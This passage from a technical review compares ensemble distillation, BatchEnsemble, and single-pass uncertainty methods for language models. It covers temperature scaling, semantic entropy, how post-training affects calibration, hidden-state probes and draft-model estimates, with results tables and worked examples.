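Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, have the student predict a Dirichlet distribution instead. Its loss on an input x is the average negative log-density of the members' predictions under that distribution:

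loss(x) = −(1/M) Σₘ log D(pₘ | α(x))

When three members give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the best-fitting parameters are about (3.2, 1.4), which give a wide distribution with an average of 0.70. If all three members give 0.7, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow in the ratio 7 to 3, so the student learns a very narrow distribution around 0.7. The student can therefore reproduce both the ensemble's average and the disagreement among its members in one pass.

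Training is difficult at first because the members' predictions on training images are mostly close to 0 or 1, while the untrained student's distribution is centered on equal probabilities. Malinin and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature, which moves the members' predictions toward equal probabilities, and lower it to 1 as training continues.

Their students approached the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and were better than ordinary networks and ordinary students at catching mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs. These results are consistent with Shen and colleagues' favorable results for networks that copy an ensemble.

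Malinin and colleagues warn that a Dirichlet distribution may be too simple to describe how an ensemble behaves. Distilling only on the training data is another likely weakness, because the members mostly agree there and the student has to extrapolate how much they would disagree on other inputs.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble tries to fit several members into one network from the start. The members share each weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it entry by entry with the product of two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ:

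Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, four separate members need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. A program can compute all the members' predictions together by putting several copies of the input in one batch.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to be worth averaging. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, the most heavily corrupted images and images of house numbers. Both kinds of ensemble had four members, and Monte Carlo dropout used four passes.

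| Method | Accuracy, clean | NLL, clean | ECE, clean | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

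BatchEnsemble did about as well as a single network. Disagreement among its members was only 0.002 on clean images and 0.010 on house numbers, compared with 0.037 and 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and nearly always predicted the same class.

Zamyatin and colleagues note that networks with shared weights can produce only a tiny fraction of the combinations available to separate networks. This does not by itself explain the result, since even that fraction could include networks that behave very differently. Their experiments are better evidence, but they cover only small networks trained for 75 passes through the data. The BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from the extra capacity, but they have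 not tested this.

### What each option costs

The table gives approximate costs relative to one ordinary network, for an ensemble of M members.

| Option | Training | Stored weights | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |
| One network with M times the parameters, same data | M | M | M |
| Ensemble split halfway through training | (M + 1)/2 | M | M |
| BatchEnsemble | up to M | about 1 | M, in one batch |
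| Distilled student the size of one member | M + 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single network with M times the parameters takes about as much computation per forward pass as the whole ensemble. A larger network therefore helps a user with limited computation only if it can match the ensemble with fewer than M times the parameters. BatchEnsemble mainly saves memory. In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, it needed 11.2 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble, but it took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

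Distillation takes the most compute of these options to train but the least to run. Replacing a five-member ensemble with a single student takes about six training runs instead of five, but saves four forward passes on every prediction. This is worthwhile unless the developers retrain the model often and use it only occasionally.

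## Single-pass uncertainty in language models

Few people can train or run several copies of a large language model, so users need one-pass uncertainty estimates even more than in image classification. These estimates are also harder to get, because most users want to know whether a whole answer is right, and no single softmax output gives that probability. JUCAL's text classifiers chose only among a few fixed classes, and the scaling laws for ensembles of language models concerned only the next token.

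### Two meanings of temperature

The temperature of a language model usually means its sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. Users choose it to suit the task, such as a low value for code or a high one for story ideas, and need no labeled data. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a model with a sampling temperature of 0.5 picks the top token 87% of the time, but the token may be right more or less often than that.

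Temperature scaling uses the same formula to correct the probabilities, and it need not change the text. For example, a program can always output the most likely token and report that token's probability at a fitted temperature of 1.5.

The two meanings of temperature overlap when a method estimates uncertainty by sampling several answers, because the sampling temperature affects how often the answers differ. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted this temperature, noting that earlier researchers had simply set it to 0.5 or 1.

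### From tokens to answers

A language model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Longer answers get lower probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. This mean can be high even when the token that determines the answer has a low probability. Suppose an answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The first token decides which person the answer names, and the rest complete the name. The answer has a probability of 0.49, but the geometric mean is 0.83.

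Different wordings of the same answer can also inflate the entropy over a model's outputs. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It's Paris" (0.3), "The capital is Paris" (0.2) or "Lyon" (0.1). The entropy over these four texts is 1.28 nats, although the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. The entropy over the two meanings, Paris and Lyon, is only 0.33 nats.

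Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording. The user samples several answers, often ten, and a second language model groups those that imply each other. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. With ten samples, the method generates about ten times as much text as a single answer.

### What post-training does to calibration

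A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then training it toward answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is the usual historical reference for the harm this can do to calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

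Later experiments suggest that calibration depends on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers rather than their wordings. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated when they answered directly, but step-by-step reasoning on math problems made base models miscalibrated.

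In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last two columns show how many of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were right.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident answers right, base | Confident answers right, post-trained |
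|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. This was partly because the post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers, most of them right. But a user who trusted answers with confidence above 0.95 would have been wrong 11% to 26% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% before post-training.

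The prompts also differed. The base models saw a few example questions and answers, while the post-trained models used their normal chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the base models' plain prompts, confident errors fell but remained 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase, but their counts suggest a more even division between weights and format, because removing the chat format eliminated between 49% and 85% of it. The chat format may also raise the geometric mean by adding predictable words to the answers.

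Overconfidence in language models has several plausible causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes evidence that the reward models used in post-training score confident responses higher whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

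Another problem with DPO is that its loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap between the preferred and rejected answers becomes. Huang and colleagues tried capping this gap. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass the difference was only 39 errors, so the cap mainly prevents damage from long training. The capped model's ECE was still 0.332 after eight passes.

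### How much a fitted temperature repairs

Lamb and colleagues tested temperature scaling on three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one temperature to token predictions, sampled ten answers per question at that temperature, and grouped the answers by meaning. The table gives the AUROC for detecting Qwen-2.5-7B's mistakes with semantic entropy, where each group is weighted by the number of answers in it. The model answers from a passage of text in SQuAD and from memory in the other two datasets.

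| Correction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| Temperature fixed at 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Platt scaling | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.665 |
| A temperature for each token | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

Temperature scaling hardly changes how a classifier ranks its inputs by uncertainty, but it substantially changes the ranking when uncertainty is estimated from a language model's sampled answers, because it changes which answers are sampled. If the temperature is too low, the same answer appears every time even when the model assigns substantial probability to alternatives, and if it is too high, the samples disagree on questions that the model can answer.

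The method in the fourth row is adaptive temperature scaling. A small extra network takes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, as input and outputs a temperature for every position in the text. Lamb and colleagues argue that this method overfits to filler words, which make up much of any answer but have little effect on its meaning. A single temperature cannot overfit in this way, but the per-token method still performed best on Natural Questions with one of the other ways of weighting the groups.

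*DiCal* (2026) names two 2024 methods that calibrate a model from its hidden states. One is adaptive temperature scaling. The other predicts a single temperature for a whole task, so a user can calibrate the model on a new task without labeled answers. A third approach also avoids labels, by using the better-calibrated base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

#### When the confidence is a single number

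Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found temperature scaling much less effective in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. They had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness and hate speech. A rating counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. They then fitted several corrections to the models' confidence, using 1,000 examples for each. The table shows three of the results.

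| Model and source of confidence | ECE, original | ECE, Platt | ECE, temperature | Brier, original | Brier, Platt | Brier, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, stated in words | 0.533 | 0.031 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, stated in words | 0.431 | 0.024 | 0.212 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.183 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.250 |

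Beta scaling is related to Platt scaling but more flexible, and it gave almost the same results. Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They observe that Platt and Beta scaling compress the scores into a narrow band around the model's overall accuracy, while temperature scaling keeps the scores' order and so still separates better answers from worse ones.

This argument is unconvincing. Platt scaling also keeps the order as long as its fitted slope is positive. Wang and colleagues say that Platt and Beta scaling have high Brier scores, but in their results both have lower Brier scores than temperature scaling for every model.

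Temperature scaling probably did poorly because raising T moves a yes-or-no confidence toward 0.5 but never past it. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every rating but only 20% are right. Temperature scaling can at best lower the confidence to 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.25. Platt scaling also has an offset, so it can lower the confidence to 0.2, which gives an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and confidence measure, the Brier score after temperature scaling was between 0.247 and 0.258, about what a constant confidence of 0.5 would give.

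Temperature scaling suits token probabilities, where a high temperature can spread the probability over thousands of tokens. For a single confidence score, Platt scaling is safer if the model is often wrong. The narrow band of scores it produces probably means that the original confidence contained little information about which ratings were right.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidence. This lowered the average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228 without human labels for training. Platt scaling, which needs human labels, lowered it to 0.023.

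### Signals from one answer

#### Token probabilities

The uncertainty estimates that require the least computation use the probabilities the model already computes while writing its answer. The program can multiply the token probabilities, take their geometric mean, or average the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. None of these requires another pass, but the user needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

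#### Self-assessment

A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A related method, P(True), takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The program shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true.
3. The program reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" and divides the first by their sum.

This needs a second call to the model, but a very short one.

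*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2023 work in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for rating texts. Across the four models with accessible probabilities, ECE was 0.18 to 0.23 for the geometric mean of token probabilities, 0.43 to 0.54 for stated confidence, and 0.36 to 0.69 for P(True). On a smaller sample, confidence based on agreement among repeated ratings did no better than self-assessment, with an ECE of 0.43 to 0.65 across all eight models. A model can consistently give a rating that people disagree with.

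Filtering labels by a model's stated confidence can move an estimate further from the human result. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge whether sentences in the minutes of the US Federal Reserve favored tighter monetary policy, then estimated how this stance varied with inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences with a stated confidence above 90 lowered the model's coefficient to 0.026.

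#### Probes on hidden states

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy without sampling several answers each time:

1. Sample several answers to each of many training questions, compute the semantic entropy, and label it high or low.
2. Store the model's hidden state from one pass over each question.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.
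4. For a new question, run the model once and apply the regression.

One version of the probe reads the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, so it can flag uncertainty before the model has written anything. The probe needs no correct answers for training because its labels come from the model's own samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that using a probe instead of full semantic entropy reduces precision by about 10%.

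The method resembles distilling an ensemble's disagreement into one network and has a similar limitation, because the probe can be no better at detecting errors than the semantic entropy it imitates. Huang and colleagues took questions on which a post-trained model had made a confident error and sampled ten more answers to each. They found that 68% of the errors were stable, meaning that the same wrong answer recurred. Semantic entropy is low in these cases, so an accurate probe would not flag them.

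### One answer against many

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 21 methods on trivia, math problems and programming tasks, and scored them on seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective prediction. For answers without written reasoning, two sampling methods, Deg and EigV, had the best average rank. Deg averages the disagreement between pairs of sampled answers, and EigV uses the same comparisons to estimate how many different meanings the answers have. The probability of the whole answer ranked next and was the best single-pass signal, ahead of self-assessment.

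The average hides a large difference between model families. The table gives the AUROC for catching mistakes on TriviaQA.

| Signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.590 |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
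| Semantic entropy (sampling) | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Deg (sampling) | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

For Qwen3-4B, the answer's probability and P(True) were clearly better than sampling and took a fraction of the computation. For the Llama models, sampling was far better, and P(True) was close to chance. A user therefore needs to test the signals on the model they plan to use. The comparison is rough because the methods do not seem to have scored the same answers. On the math problems, the precision figures for Qwen3-1.7B imply that the answers scored by self-assessment were right much more often than those scored by the other methods.

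Sampling was more valuable when the model wrote out its reasoning. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned through the math problems, Deg, which compares several attempts at the same problem, had an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.708 for the answer's probability and 0.575 for stated confidence. Reasoning can go wrong in a different place on each attempt, which gives Deg more differences to detect.

Repeated sampling still misses many confident errors. With DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the comparison, Deg scored only 0.573 on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues tried to filter out Llama-3-8B's confident errors while keeping at least 97% of its correct answers. Ten samples reduced the errors from 324 to 302, and a simple entropy threshold reduced them to 308. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training. This conflicts with the much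 higher scores that Lamb and colleagues and Ou and colleagues measured on post-trained models. The 0.51 figure appears in a discussion of confident errors, so it may not apply to ordinary questions.

### Sampling one model is not an ensemble

Ten answers sampled from one model all come from the same weights, unlike the answers of a ten-member ensemble. More samples estimate that model's probabilities more precisely, but they give no information about what a separately trained model would have answered.

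Semantic entropy corresponds to the total entropy of one network's prediction and cannot be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If one model always dates a battle to 1912 and another, trained separately, always dates it to 1921, sampling either model ten times gives ten identical answers and a semantic entropy of zero, while an ensemble of the two would reveal the disagreement. Conversely, semantic entropy is high when a model is asked to name any prime number, because its samples vary widely, but every model in an ensemble could spread its answers over the primes in the same way, in which case the ensemble would show no disagreement.

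It remains unclear how well single-pass signals would do against a real ensemble of language models. Ou and colleagues listed deep ensembles and ensembles of LoRA adapters in their survey but tested neither, so the success of sampling in their experiments is not evidence for or against ensembles.

### Draft models as a stand-in for an ensemble

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to approximate an ensemble of large models with several small ones. Some systems already run a small draft model beside a large one to save time. The draft proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Park and colleagues use the predictions of several drafts to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty about each token:

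estimate = (1/K) Σₖ KL(qₖ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here qₖ is the prediction of draft k, q̄ is the average of the K drafts' predictions, and p is the large model's prediction, which approximates the average prediction of an ensemble of large models. The first term measures how much the drafts disagree, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model's prediction. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens. If two drafts give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the large model gives it 0.8, the first term is 0.102 nats and the second is 0.028 nats.

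The large model had 8 billion parameters, and the six drafts had 3 billion each. To make the drafts differ, Park and colleagues trained them on separate parts of a set of the large model's answers to school math problems. To get p, they trained another model to match randomly altered copies of the large model, so that a single pass gives roughly the copies' average.

Training the drafts lowered the root-mean-square error of the estimates from 0.327 to 0.204 and raised their rank correlation with the reference values from 0.878 to 0.917. It also improved calibration slightly, lowering the ECE from 0.076 to 0.058. But it did not help to catch wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts and 0.785 with untrained ones, compared with 0.782 for an existing method that runs three altered copies of the large model.

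The reference values are a weakness because they came from three copies of one model with random noise added to the weights. Copies that share most of their training disagree much less than separately trained models, so these results do not show that the drafts can reproduce the disagreement of a true ensemble. The second term of the estimate can also be large simply because the drafts are too small to solve a problem the large model can solve.

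Park and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, which holds only if the drafts are already running for another purpose. A system that uses drafts to save time usually needs only one. Six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one 8-billion-parameter pass require about 3.3 times the computation of the large model alone, slightly more than running three altered copies of it. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total falls to 1.75 times the large model's computation, and the AUROC is 0.778.
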